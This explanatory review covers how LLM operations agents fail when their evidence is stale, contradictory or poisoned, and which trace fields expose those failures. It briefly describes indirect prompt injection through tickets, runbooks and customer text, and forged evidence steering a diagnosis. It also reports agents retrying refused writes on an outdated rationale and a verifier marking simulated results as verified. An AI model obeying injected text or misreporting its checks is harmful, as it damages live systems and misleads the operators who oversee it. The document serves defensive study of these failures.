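# How LLM agents in operations fail on bad evidence, and which trace signals reveal it

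## Operations agents, the evidence they read and the traces they leave

An operations agent is a language model with tools that investigates IT, network or security systems and may change them. Its work usually starts with an alarm. The agent queries the systems that hold measurements and records, forms a diagnosis, and then recommends a remedy to a person or carries it out. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and keeps its state between steps. Evidence is everything the agent reads and relies on. Much of it is telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system emits about itself. The rest consists of tickets, configuration files, messages, stored memories and runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known kinds of incident.

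Attempts to automate this work are older than language models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, trace the term AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) to the research firm Gartner in 2016. Earlier machine-learning tools needed features that engineers built by hand, and they often lost accuracy after small changes to the software they watched. They mostly sorted incidents or suggested solutions, and left the repair to people. A language model can read a ticket or a log without hand-built features, and it can write scripts and call tools, so it can get closer to making the repair. But this also means that a paragraph in a runbook, or a complaint that a customer typed into a form, can contribute to a command on a live system.

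### From alarm to remedy

Suppose an online shop releases version 42 of checkout, the service that takes payments, at 14:00. At 14:10 an alarm fires because checkout is responding too slowly. The agent looks up recent changes and finds the release. It compares response times before and after 14:00, checks that there is no unusual rush of customers, and concludes that version 42 is slow. The right fix is to roll back to version 41.

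The incident is invented but ordinary. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of network and IT operations agents, uses a similar case, a latency alarm after a routine deployment, as its running example. The agent in that example looks up the recent changes and the service's owner, runs a few queries to distinguish between the possible causes, and proposes a mitigation. Any write action, meaning a tool call that changes a system, must then pass a check outside the model, called a gate.

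An agent's authority determines how much of this process it may carry out alone. Bilal and colleagues distinguish four levels. A read-only assistant finds and summarises information. An analyst runs diagnostic queries and reports a probable cause. A planner drafts changes and may execute some of them within narrow limits. At the highest level, a closed-loop controller repeatedly makes changes and verifies the results.

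Their survey also indicates how little evidence exists about the upper levels. The team searched 16 families of sources for work published between January 2020 and 28 August 2026, and kept older papers where current systems build on them. The search logged 4,886 records. Screening and later updates left 185 for the team's counts, and only 28 of those evaluate a language model on an operational task. The 28 include 13 working systems: one assistant, seven analysts and five planners. Six of the eight systems that only read had some connection to production, whereas researchers tested four of the five planners in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 studies covers the whole chain from a proposed change through independent verification and execution to rollback.

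These counts come from records that five authors screened and coded without independent duplication or a preregistered protocol. They also leave out agents that companies describe only in engineering reports or not at all. The direction of the finding is still plausible, because a team can evaluate a diagnosis against past incidents without touching a live system but cannot evaluate a repair that way.

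### The state that the agent never sees

Bilal and colleagues write the loop from evidence to action in three short expressions, which they offer as a common vocabulary and not as a theorem about any real deployment:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)  oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ)  aₜ ∈ Aₖ

Here xₜ is the true state of the system at step t, including every queue and running process. The observation oₜ is what a tool returns, and aₜ is the action. The sign ~ means "is drawn from", so P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and O gives the probability of each reading given the current state. Aₖ is the set of actions available to an agent at authority level k. It depends on that level's reading tools, writing tools and gates.

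The agent can learn about xₜ only through oₜ, which leaves out some information. A metric such as average response time reduces thousands of events to one number, so quite different failures can produce similar curves. Logs contain only what the programmers decided to record, and software often reduces each line to a fixed template with a few variable parts before analysis. Request traces follow single user requests through the services that handle them, but most large installations keep only a sample, and a service without instrumentation leaves a gap in the trace. Zhang and colleagues point out that metrics often get lost in transmission or storage, so a missing value does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the system.

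At step t, the agent must choose its action aₜ using only its history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). Suppose the shop could be in one of two states. In the first, version 42 is slow. In the second, a failing database is slow and the release is not the cause. If every query so far would have returned the same readings in both states, the agent has the same grounds for a rollback in both, even though a rollback would be useless in the second. A more capable model does not remove this limit, but another query might if its result differs between the two states.

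In practice, people and other programs also change the system while the agent works. The expressions include only the agent's own action, so a colleague's deployment at 14:12 has to count as part of the chance in P. O also describes a reading of the present state, which roughly fits a live metric but not a runbook. A runbook describes an earlier state of the system, say xₜ₋ₛ, and its text doesn't change when the system does. Text from an attacker need not depend on the system's state at all, since the attacker chooses it for its effect on the agent.

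Operators also keep descriptions of the system's desired state, such as a configuration file that names the intended version. Bilal and colleagues measure the mismatch as Δₜ = d(desired state, realised state), where d is a distance suited to the domain, such as the number of broken rules or the size of the difference between two configurations. A remedy should reduce Δₜ. But the realised state is also measured, so an agent working from bad evidence can compute a shrinking mismatch while the real one grows.

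### Who can write the evidence, and how fast it ages

Since the agent cannot inspect the state, it has to judge evidence largely by its provenance, the record of who or what wrote each item, when, in which version and through which channel. Bilal and colleagues sort operational material by trust and by freshness. Their trust classes depend largely on who can write the item. Authoritative items, such as policies and signed configuration baselines, come through a controlled process. Advisory items, such as runbooks and tickets, are written by people in the organisation under less control. Untrusted items include free-form chat logs and material from outside. The table also shows how quickly each kind of item usually goes out of date, with examples from the checkout incident.

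| Who can write it | Ages within minutes or hours | Ages over weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| A few authorised people or systems (authoritative) | The deployment record that names version 42 as live | The policy that limits who may roll back a release |
| Engineers and support staff (advisory) | A note in the open incident ticket | The runbook for slow checkout |
| Outsiders (untrusted) | A log line that repeats text a customer typed | A troubleshooting guide from an outside website |

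Bilal and colleagues class telemetry as mixed, and even one log file can hold fields that belong in different trust classes. The shop's own instruments produce the response times, which an outsider can hardly write directly. But a log line from the same service may contain a product review, file name or browser identifier that a stranger supplied.

Trust and age vary independently. An authoritative configuration baseline can drift from the live system, and a log line that is one second old can be made up by a customer. An item can also change its place in the table without anyone editing it. For example, a runbook that tells the reader to search for a certain log message goes out of date when a programmer rewords the message. Bilal and colleagues propose that an agent may use untrusted material to form hypotheses, but must not base a write action on it without an independent check.

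The kinds of bad evidence follow from these two axes. **Stale evidence** was true when recorded but is no longer true when the agent acts on it. A deployment record from 13:55 that names version 41 as live is stale at 14:10. Age alone does not determine whether evidence is stale, since a two-year-old policy may still apply when a four-minute-old reading does not.

Evidence is **contradictory** when two or more pieces cannot all be true of the system at the same time. If the deployment record shows version 42 on every server at 14:10 but the servers report version 41 at that moment, one of them is wrong. Response times of 0.3 seconds at 13:55 and 2.4 seconds at 14:10 do not contradict each other, because both can be correct. Without the times, an agent cannot tell whether two different readings contradict each other.

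**Poisoned evidence** is evidence that an attacker has written or altered so that an agent will rely on it. For example, an agent that accepts a forged ticket blaming the database for the delay reasons its way to the wrong repair. In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent treats this data as orders. The injection is indirect because the attacker never needs access to the agent's own input and only has to write somewhere the agent will look. Bilal and colleagues list tickets, runbooks, chat logs, past incident reports and customer text as possible entry points. They treat manipulated telemetry separately, as a failure of the integrity of evidence and not merely of the agent's reasoning.

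Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish fault, error and failure, and an investigator can use these terms to describe how a bad item of evidence leads to a damaged system. A fault is a cause, such as an outdated line in a runbook. An error is a part of the run's state that is wrong as a result, such as a diagnosis that blames the database. A failure is a departure from correct service that others can observe, such as a shop losing payments because the agent restarted a healthy database. A fault can lie unused for months, and an agent can correct an error after a later query, before it does harm. The fault origin of a failed run is the earliest step at which the run's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure, and it may come long before the command that did the damage.

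The words apply to both the shop and the agent's run, which can cause confusion. In the shop's chain, slow code in version 42 is the fault and slow responses to customers are the failure. The agent's run has a separate chain, so the run can fail even if the agent finds the shop's fault, for example because the agent rolls back the wrong service.

### What an agent trace records

An agent trace is the ordered record of one agent run: its inputs, model outputs, tool calls with arguments, results and approvals. Bilal and colleagues reduce this to a core of n pairs,

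E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ)),

in which τᵢ is the i-th tool call, including its arguments, and yᵢ is the output of that call. The calls are typed, which means that each has a fixed name and declared arguments, such as a service and a version number, in place of a free-form command. With E in hand a reviewer can see what the agent queried, and can judge whether the results were sufficient for the action that followed.

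Unlike an agent trace, a request trace records the path of one customer's request through the shop's services. The services write it whether or not an agent is at work. An agent may read request traces as evidence, and they then appear inside the agent trace as part of some output yᵢ.

A sound run of the checkout incident could leave the following agent trace. The tool names and readings are illustrative.

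| Step | Time | Tool call and arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10:20 | get_alarm(service=checkout) | Response time 2.4 s, limit 0.8 s; fired at 14:10 |
| 2 | 14:10:50 | list_releases(service=checkout, since=12:00) | Version 42 live at 14:00, replacing version 41 |
| 3 | 14:11:20 | query_metrics(service=checkout, from=13:30, to=14:11) | 0.3 s until 14:00, then a climb to 2.4 s; request rate flat |
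| 4 | 14:12:00 | query_request_traces(service=checkout, from=14:05, to=14:12) | Delay inside checkout; database calls normal |
| 5 | 14:12:40 | get_runbook(name=checkout-latency) | Revision 9, valid for version 40 and later: roll back a slow release |
| 6 | 14:13:10 | request_approval(action=rollback, service=checkout, to=41) | Approved by the on-call engineer at 14:14:00 |
| 7 | 14:14:10 | rollback(service=checkout, to=41) | Version 41 live at 14:15:30 |
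| 8 | 14:20:40 | query_metrics(service=checkout, from=14:15, to=14:20) | Response time 0.3 s |

Only step 7, the rollback, changes the shop. Step 2 identifies a release as a possible cause of the slowdown, but that alone would be weak grounds for a rollback, because the two can coincide by chance. Steps 3 and 4 test other explanations. The flat request rate is evidence against a rush of customers, and the normal database calls are evidence against a failing database. The approval in step 6 names the service and the version, so the investigator can check that the engineer approved the same action that ran. The agent takes a fresh reading in step 8 because the rollback tool's output doesn't prove that customers were better off.

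The order of the steps does not establish which output the agent relied on. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two relations that a plain list of calls does not separate. Evidence supports a decision if it gives a good reason for it, and influences the decision if the decision actually depended on it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Linking effects back to their sources therefore takes further analysis, which can only use the fields that someone chose to record.

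### The fields of a usable record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, publishes naming conventions for records of generative AI. Each record is a span, which covers one timed operation such as a model call or a tool call. Request traces also consist of spans, so the same software can store and display both kinds of trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover model calls, document retrieval and tool execution, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add creating and invoking an agent.

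These texts describe an unfinished standard, labeled "Development". The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The post also mentions newer records for planning and memory operations. The table compares what an investigator of the checkout run would want with the fields the conventions had before the move.

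| Field | What it would settle in the checkout run | What the conventions before the transfer provided |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The order of steps, and the age of each reading when the rollback ran | Timing of each operation; no field for when someone wrote the evidence |
| Source | Which store supplied the runbook or the release list | An identifier for the data source; identifiers of retrieved documents on request |
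| Version | Whether revision 9 of the runbook applied to version 42 | The agent's version and the model's name; no version field for a document |
| Arguments | Which service and version the agent rolled back | Tool arguments on request |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and under whose account | The agent's identifier and name; no field for the account behind a tool call |
| Approval | Who allowed the rollback, and in what exact form | No field |

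The largest gap is in the content that is recorded only on request. By default, instrumentation records no instructions, inputs or outputs, and tool arguments and results are also optional. OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for this: the content is often large, it may contain sensitive data, and regulations or access rules may forbid keeping it beside ordinary telemetry. But the missing content severely limits an investigation. A default record of the checkout run could contain eight tool names with their times and any error codes, but not the version the agent rolled back to or anything it had read beforehand.

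An operator can turn on content recording, or keep the content in a separate store with its own access rules and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, although the text before the transfer still listed a common format for these references as future work. Operators need to add the missing fields themselves. In the checkout run, the trace contains the runbook's revision and the engineer's approval because the tools returned them as output. If the runbook tool had returned only the runbook's text, the investigator could not have told which revision the agent had read, even with full content recording.

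No recording format can capture everything about a run. Wang notes that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, so an investigator sees at most the stated grounds for a step. The true state xₜ does not appear in E either. Every yᵢ is an observation, including the final reading of 0.3 seconds, so if the telemetry is false, even a complete trace will contain false readings.

The trace also does not show what would have happened under different conditions. Response times recovered after the rollback, which fits the diagnosis, but they might have recovered without it, for example if version 42 was slow only while it filled an empty cache. The investigator may also want to know whether the agent would have chosen a rollback without the runbook in step 5. A second run in production cannot settle either question, because the shop's state has changed since 14:10 and the model may answer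 differently to identical input. Researchers can come much closer in a testbed, where they introduce the fault themselves, so they know that part of the state, and can repeat the scenario many times with a single piece of evidence changed.

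## Stale evidence

In the checkout run, the agent rolled back version 42 a little over three minutes after it had looked up the release. If the approval had taken longer, someone else could have changed checkout in the meantime, while the agent's context still named version 42 as live. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define this condition formally. An observation oᵢ is stale at step j if it is still in the agent's context Cⱼ and no longer matches what the same read of the resource R would return:

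stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

The agent has oᵢ, but it doesn't have readⱼ(R) unless it reads R again. It therefore can't tell from its context alone whether a reading is stale, although an old timestamp may give it reason to suspect so.

### How evidence goes out of date

*FixItFlow* (2026), a paper on automatically writing troubleshooting guides for cloud services, lists outdated commands among the common defects of runbooks. Runbooks go out of date partly because other work takes priority over updating them. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, studied a production operations agent over 17 weeks and 232 incidents. The team expected its on-call engineers to update the runbook after an incident but did not enforce this, and live incidents took priority. The agent's instructions still required it to consult the runbook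 first. A search tool then supplied the five best-matching fragments of the documentation. The team kept the runbook in a repository that dates every edit, but a fragment includes that date only if the indexing software copies it.

Even a date or a version range may not show that evidence is stale. Revision 9 of the checkout runbook is marked for version 40 and later. Suppose version 42 stores orders in a new format that version 41 cannot read. The runbook's advice to roll back a slow release is now dangerous, but its wording is unchanged and its stated range still includes version 42.

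Telemetry can be out of date when it arrives. A metrics tool queried at 14:22 may return an average over the previous ten minutes, or a value cached at 14:16. Replicas, which are copies of a database, can also lag behind the original, as Zheng, Long and colleagues point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). A stale reading, such as 2.4 seconds, reaches the model in the same format as a fresh one. The time of the tool call shows when the agent queried the tool, which may be minutes after the measurement. Querying again doesn't necessarily help, because the cache may return the same value.

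Other readings are current when they arrive but go out of date during a long run. The harness adds each tool result to the context and usually leaves it there unchanged. According to *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share systems, an agent keeps treating a value it has read as current until the harness triggers a new read or reports the change. Models are also poor at noticing how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with time gaps between messages. The models often ignored the gap when deciding whether to call a tool again, so they sometimes reused old results and sometimes repeated calls unnecessarily.

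An agent with stored memories can apply a conclusion from one incident to another. It might have noted in March that the payment database was slowing checkout and that a restart helped. The shop may have replaced that database since, but the note still looks like sound advice, and it probably doesn't list the conditions under which the restart worked. One of the two core tools of D'Antonio and Xie's agent was a store of its earlier ticket responses, so production systems already use such notes.

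### A change between the check and the write

Suppose the agent reads at 14:12 that version 42 is live and asks for approval to roll back, but the on-call engineer is busy. At 14:20 a colleague ships version 43, which corrects the slow code and keeps the rest of the release. The approval arrives at 14:24, and at 14:25 the agent rolls checkout back to version 41. The rollback removes the fix and everything else that version 42 introduced. The agent then takes its usual fresh reading and finds a response time of 0.3 seconds, because version 41 was fast too, so the run passes the agent's own test.

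Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. The older examples come from operating systems, where a program checks a file by name and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that operate web browsers. Let s_c be the state at the check, s_u the state at the use, and Bind(a, s) the concrete thing that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when

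s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The agent meant to replace version 42 but replaced version 43. The error would be worse with a rollback tool that accepts "previous version" as its argument. That argument would refer to version 41 at 14:12 but version 42 at 14:25, so running the same command at the later time would restore the slow release.

A simple model gives the size of the risk. If changes to checkout arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that none arrives during a delay d is exp(−r d). The chance that the reading is outdated is therefore

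P(outdated) = 1 − exp(−r d).

With two changes an hour and a delay of 13 minutes, r d is 2 × 13/60, or about 0.43, and the chance is 35%. If the agent re-reads the version one minute before the write, the chance falls to 3%.

The formula underestimates the chance of an outdated reading during incidents, because changes cluster there. The alarm that starts the agent also brings engineers, who restart services, switch features off and ship fixes, while automatic systems add capacity. Incidents also tend to begin in periods of change, since configuration changes are a leading cause of outages. Over a month, there are long quiet spells in which a reading stays current for longer than the formula predicts, but the agent works in the busy spells. If there are six changes an hour during the incident, the chance that a reading is outdated is already 10% after one minute and reaches 73% after 13 minutes.

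However, the formula counts even changes that don't matter to the action. If only a share q of changes would make the rollback wrong, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − exp(−q r d). With q at one half and two changes an hour, this chance is about 19% after 13 minutes.

### Tests of whether agents notice

Lilienthal and Hong began research on these gaps in language-model agents with *Mind the Gap* (2025). They built TOCTOU-Bench from an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 contain a read whose result must still hold when a later call runs. Their automatic detector, which used only tool descriptions, found 25% of the vulnerable call sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in plans by GPT-4o, a model that is now old. When they combined the detector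 with rewriting the user's request and merging a check and its write into one tool, the share of executed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. These figures measure opportunities for a harmful change, not actual harm.

Lilienthal and Hong also measured the gap between linked calls, which averaged 1.7 seconds in one environment. If the state changes twice an hour, the chance of a change during that gap is below 0.1%. Gaps this short matter mainly when an attacker controls the timing, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. They tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that change while the agent is planning, and report that vulnerability to such changes is widespread. When an operations agent waits for approval or investigates for half an hour, the gap is long enough for the state to change without an attacker.

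Later experiments deliberately change a value after the agent has seen it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 sixteen clinic bookings in which the location of a session changed after the agent had read it. The original page stayed available and showed the new location. The agent completed none of the bookings correctly without help, two when it was reminded to verify and given a link to the page, and fifteen when the confirmation step showed the new location.

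Opus 5 did far better in a second task, in which a reimbursement limit changed before the agent approved an insurance claim. It looked the limit up again without prompting and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right unaided and nine when the current policy appeared again before approval, although that gain was no longer significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. Opus 5 may have done better here because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions give no similar hint. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Operators who see an agent re-check one kind of value still shouldn't assume that it will re-check another.

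Liu and colleagues tested warnings more closely. They turned 40 questions into folders of documents and replaced the fact that decides each answer with a false one. As soon as the agent had read the false fact, the test software restored the true one. In the table, "alert" means a one-line notice that the file has changed, and "comparison" means that the agent had to view the old and new text before answering. Under "repair", the harness either replaced the outdated passage in the context or removed it and made the agent read the file again.

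| Model | No help | Alert | Comparison | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when no file changed, so the errors came from the outdated readings. The alert helped mainly when the agent then re-read a file. In its runs with alerts, GLM answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it re-read a file after the alert, and in 6 of the other 22. The perfect scores for repair may not generalize to production systems. The harness detected every edit because all edits went through one tool, whereas colleagues and other programs change a production system through many channels. The repair also does not update any summary or plan the agent has already derived from the old text.

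Dated memories can still mislead a model when the dates are wrong. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note together with the correct current value. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed a plain old note 19% of the time, and the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters almost never did. When the note carried misleading signs of being current, such as a newer date, the four models followed it in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, from smallest to largest. Dating the note just one day later than the correct value was enough to produce the jump. The larger models read the dates correctly, so they relied on a wrong date rather than overlooking it. An attacker could forge such a date, but ordinary software can also produce one by stamping an old note with the date it was copied.

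These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the notes were fixed text in a prompt. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on 400 everyday scenarios in which later events make a memory invalid. The best model reached 55.2% accuracy. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. An engineer who asks at 14:23 whether to roll back version 42 could lead the agent into the same mistake, because the question contains an outdated assumption.

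### Signals of staleness and their false alarms

An investigator can look for four signals of staleness in an agent trace. The table applies them to the delayed rollback.

| Signal | In the delayed checkout run | Typical false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old evidence at the moment of action | The release reading was 13 minutes old | A policy that has not changed for two years | A reading that went out of date within seconds |
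| No re-read before a write | No query of the live version after 14:12 | Nothing changed, or another output supplied the current value | A re-read that returned a cached copy |
| Different versions at read and write | The agent read 42 and replaced 43 | A change that does not affect the action, or the agent's own earlier write | A change elsewhere that leaves the version number alone |
| No timestamp on the evidence | A runbook fragment without its revision date | A live value from a tool that never returns times | Old evidence with a wrong recent date |

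An item's age matters relative to how often the item changes, and the product r d from the formula combines the two. A two-year-old policy that changes about once in ten years has an r d of 0.2. The 13-minute-old release reading has an r d of 0.43, so it deserves more suspicion. The investigator should count age from the moment of measurement. If the tool did not return that time, the time since the call is only a minimum age.

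A missing re-read shows that the agent took a risk, but the evidence may still have been current. An agent can also act correctly without re-reading the source, as Opus 5 did in most of the clinic bookings that displayed the new location.

The version mismatch is the most specific of the four. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines it as a log pattern in which an agent reads a value, another agent writes a different value to the same place, and the first agent then completes a write based on the old value. The delayed rollback fits this pattern if the second writer can be a person. The agent read 42 at 14:12, a person wrote 43 at 14:20, and the agent rolled back at 14:25. But the second writer's change usually appears only in the deployment system's log, so the investigator has to join that log to the agent trace, and the two clocks must agree.

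### What a conditional write would record

A conditional write includes the version check in the write. The rollback call would run only if version 42 were still live. At 14:25 the deployment system would find version 43 and reject the call. The trace would contain the expected version, the version found, the time and the rejection, so the investigator would not need to reconstruct the mismatch from two logs.

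Zheng and colleagues tested such checks on sixteen infrastructure operations, including the rollback of a release. They used a real database and scripted a competing change to land between the agent's check and its write. Writes without a condition were unsafe in 45.5% of all trials. A version check allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions the operations' rules covered, but it blocked 80% of the writes that would have been harmless, such as those following a change that only updated an audit field. That rate partly reflects the mix of changes the researchers chose, but it shows why a version mismatch alone does not prove that an action was wrong.

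Making a write conditional on the relevant facts is more precise. For a rollback, Zheng and colleagues required, among other things, that the release still be in degraded health. Such checks blocked none of the harmless cases and every unsafe write that the stated rules covered. They missed all five hazards that the rules left out, such as deleting a file that another table had just started to reference. In the checkout incident, this check would block the rollback once version 43 had restored the service's recorded health. If that record lagged by ten minutes, the check could still let the rollback through.

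When the scripted change fell between a separate re-read and the unconditional write immediately after it, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe. Re-reading therefore protects well against accidental changes but only weakly against an attacker who can time the change.

The trace also has to show where the expected version number came from. The harness can record it when it delivers the reading, or the model can write it into its call. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had been given. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new state's version, so the system accepted an unsafe write. This occurred in 4.9% of decisions across three small models, and never when the harness supplied the number.

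An agent may retry a write after it is refused. In a further test with four small models, Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that a change had made unsafe. The models attempted the write again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a reading from a replica, but in only 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. A refusal followed by the same command with a new version number, and no new diagnosis in between, therefore suggests that the agent updated the number but kept its outdated reason for acting.

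## Contradictory and missing evidence

Fresh readings can still disagree. If the agent checks which version of checkout is live just before rolling it back, the deployment record may show version 43 while the servers report version 42. Both readings are seconds old, so the agent can't tell from their timestamps which one to use.

Two readings contradict each other when no state of the system fits both. When evidence is missing, many states fit everything the agent has read, and some of them require different actions.

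### How sources come to disagree

Sources can conflict even when there is no attacker. *SHIELDA* (2025), a classification of exceptions in agent workflows, describes a knowledge conflict as one between sources that each look valid alone but are inconsistent with each other.

Metrics and logs often disagree because they cover different events. A metric may average all database calls, while the database's log records only calls that took more than a second. If one call in a hundred is slow, the average looks normal and the log is full of slow calls. Both are correct, and the conflict disappears once the agent knows what each source covers. The contradiction is real if both sources are supposed to count every failed payment but the metric shows 900 and the log shows 200. In that case, the logging software may be dropping lines under load.

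A runbook may give the checkout service's limit as 100 database connections when the configuration file sets it to 50. The running service may use a third value, because it read the file at startup and someone has edited the file since. An agent needs the running value to diagnose why the service is slow now, and the value in the file to predict what a restart would do.

Agents can also contradict each other. Suppose one agent checks a database's readings from before 14:00 and reports that it is healthy, while another checks those from after 14:00 and reports that it is failing. If their messages leave out the times, the agent receiving them sees a contradiction. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,430 traces in which agents failed to retrieve, interpret, share, verify or use evidence correctly. In some, a relevant result was available but agents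 ignored it or did not pass it on.

An agent can mistake missing evidence for a sign that a service is healthy. A log search with a misspelled service name returns no errors, as does a search on a healthy service. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose microservices (applications built from many small services), found that some agents did not retry a failed or empty query and stopped using that source of evidence.

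### How a model settles a conflict

Bayes' rule gives a standard for weighing conflicting evidence. Let D be the hypothesis that the database is at fault and R the hypothesis that the release is. After evidence e, the odds of D against R are

odds(D : R | e) = odds(D : R) × P(e | D) / P(e | R).

Suppose the timing of the release initially makes R four times as likely as D. A database alarm then arrives that is eight times as likely under D as under R, so the odds become 2 to 1 for D, a probability of 67%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise this to 94%. But a ticket that someone wrote after seeing the alarm adds nothing, so the probability should stay at 67%.

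Under this rule, prior belief counts once, and the order of the evidence makes no difference. Repeated reports add weight only when they have independent grounds. A source's authority matters only as far as the source is reliable on the question at hand.

Early experiments on knowledge conflict mostly tested prior belief. Researchers found out what a model had learned in training, gave it a passage that contradicted this, and recorded which answer it chose. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, point out that this work, including the ConflictQA data set from 2023, examined single responses from a model without tools. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) extends the question to tools and defines two opposite errors, where "memory" means knowledge from training:

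memory bias = P(model follows memory | tool right, memory wrong)
tool bias = P(model follows tool | tool wrong, memory right)

An operations agent can wrongly reject a tool's output or wrongly accept it. The agent cannot know from training which version of checkout is live, so it should normally trust a tool for that. But it should doubt a tool that reports a negative response time, because general knowledge is enough to rule that out.

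More recent tests suggest that models do not consistently trust some sources over others. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 238 simulated tasks, each with one conflict. To succeed, a model had to detect the conflict explicitly and avoid exposing or changing protected data. The table gives human-checked success rates for five of the models.

| Model | User's false claim against general knowledge | Customer's details against the account record | Outdated record against current record |
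|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best of all nine models on outdated records and worst on false claims. In one task, a user who believed that sushi came from Korea asked for the import tariff, and most models calculated it for Korea, though their training data presumably showed that sushi is Japanese. Lyu and colleagues ran each task only once, in retail and personal-assistant settings, so the figures may not carry over to operations. They are still a reason not to assume that a model will handle one kind of conflict as well as it handles another.

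I have less evidence on order, repetition and authority, because these tests did not vary them separately. The misleading dates in Hu and Ramachandran's experiment are one case of apparent authority. Order can matter because an agent's first explanation influences what it looks for next. *Beyond Fault Localization* describes a run in which the agent fixated on an advertising service whose readings were always noisy, and never examined the storage server that had caused the incident. Repetition is a particular risk in long runs, where a false reading can reappear in a summary, a plan and a message to another agent.

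An agent can notice a conflict in the evidence without resolving it. Sun and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness on question-answering tasks, many of which required web searches. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% on a combined measure of precision and recall for recognising conflicts in one set of tasks. But on another set, only 13.9% of its wrong answers acknowledged any uncertainty, and the figure for GPT-5 was 1.6%.

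Adding an instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised both figures to about 61%, so the models could evidently express doubt when asked. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, a drop that Sun and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. An operator who adds such an instruction should check that it doesn't also make the diagnoses worse.

### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

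In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how errors enter and persist in whole runs. Most of their runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs on question-answering tasks. Of these 184, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent directs several specialists, and 126 came from automatically assembled teams of agents. A second collection, MAD, supplied a few runs from other systems. Claude, a language model, read each selected run in full and recorded where the first fault entered, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. The main results cover 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When.

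In the Who&When runs, faults began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, or about step 6 of a 33-step run. The median distance from a fault's origin to the failing output was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 40 faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 25 were fabrications (such as a lookup result that no tool had returned), and 10 were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

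In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), either no agent mentioned the evidence (41 runs) or an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged (19 runs). In one of these 60, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified.

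An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 14 other runs, an agent voiced uncertainty but nobody acted on it. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none completely removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it. In the checkout incident, an agent that wrongly blames the database might restart it, see no improvement, and then switch to a replica because it still thinks the database is at fault.

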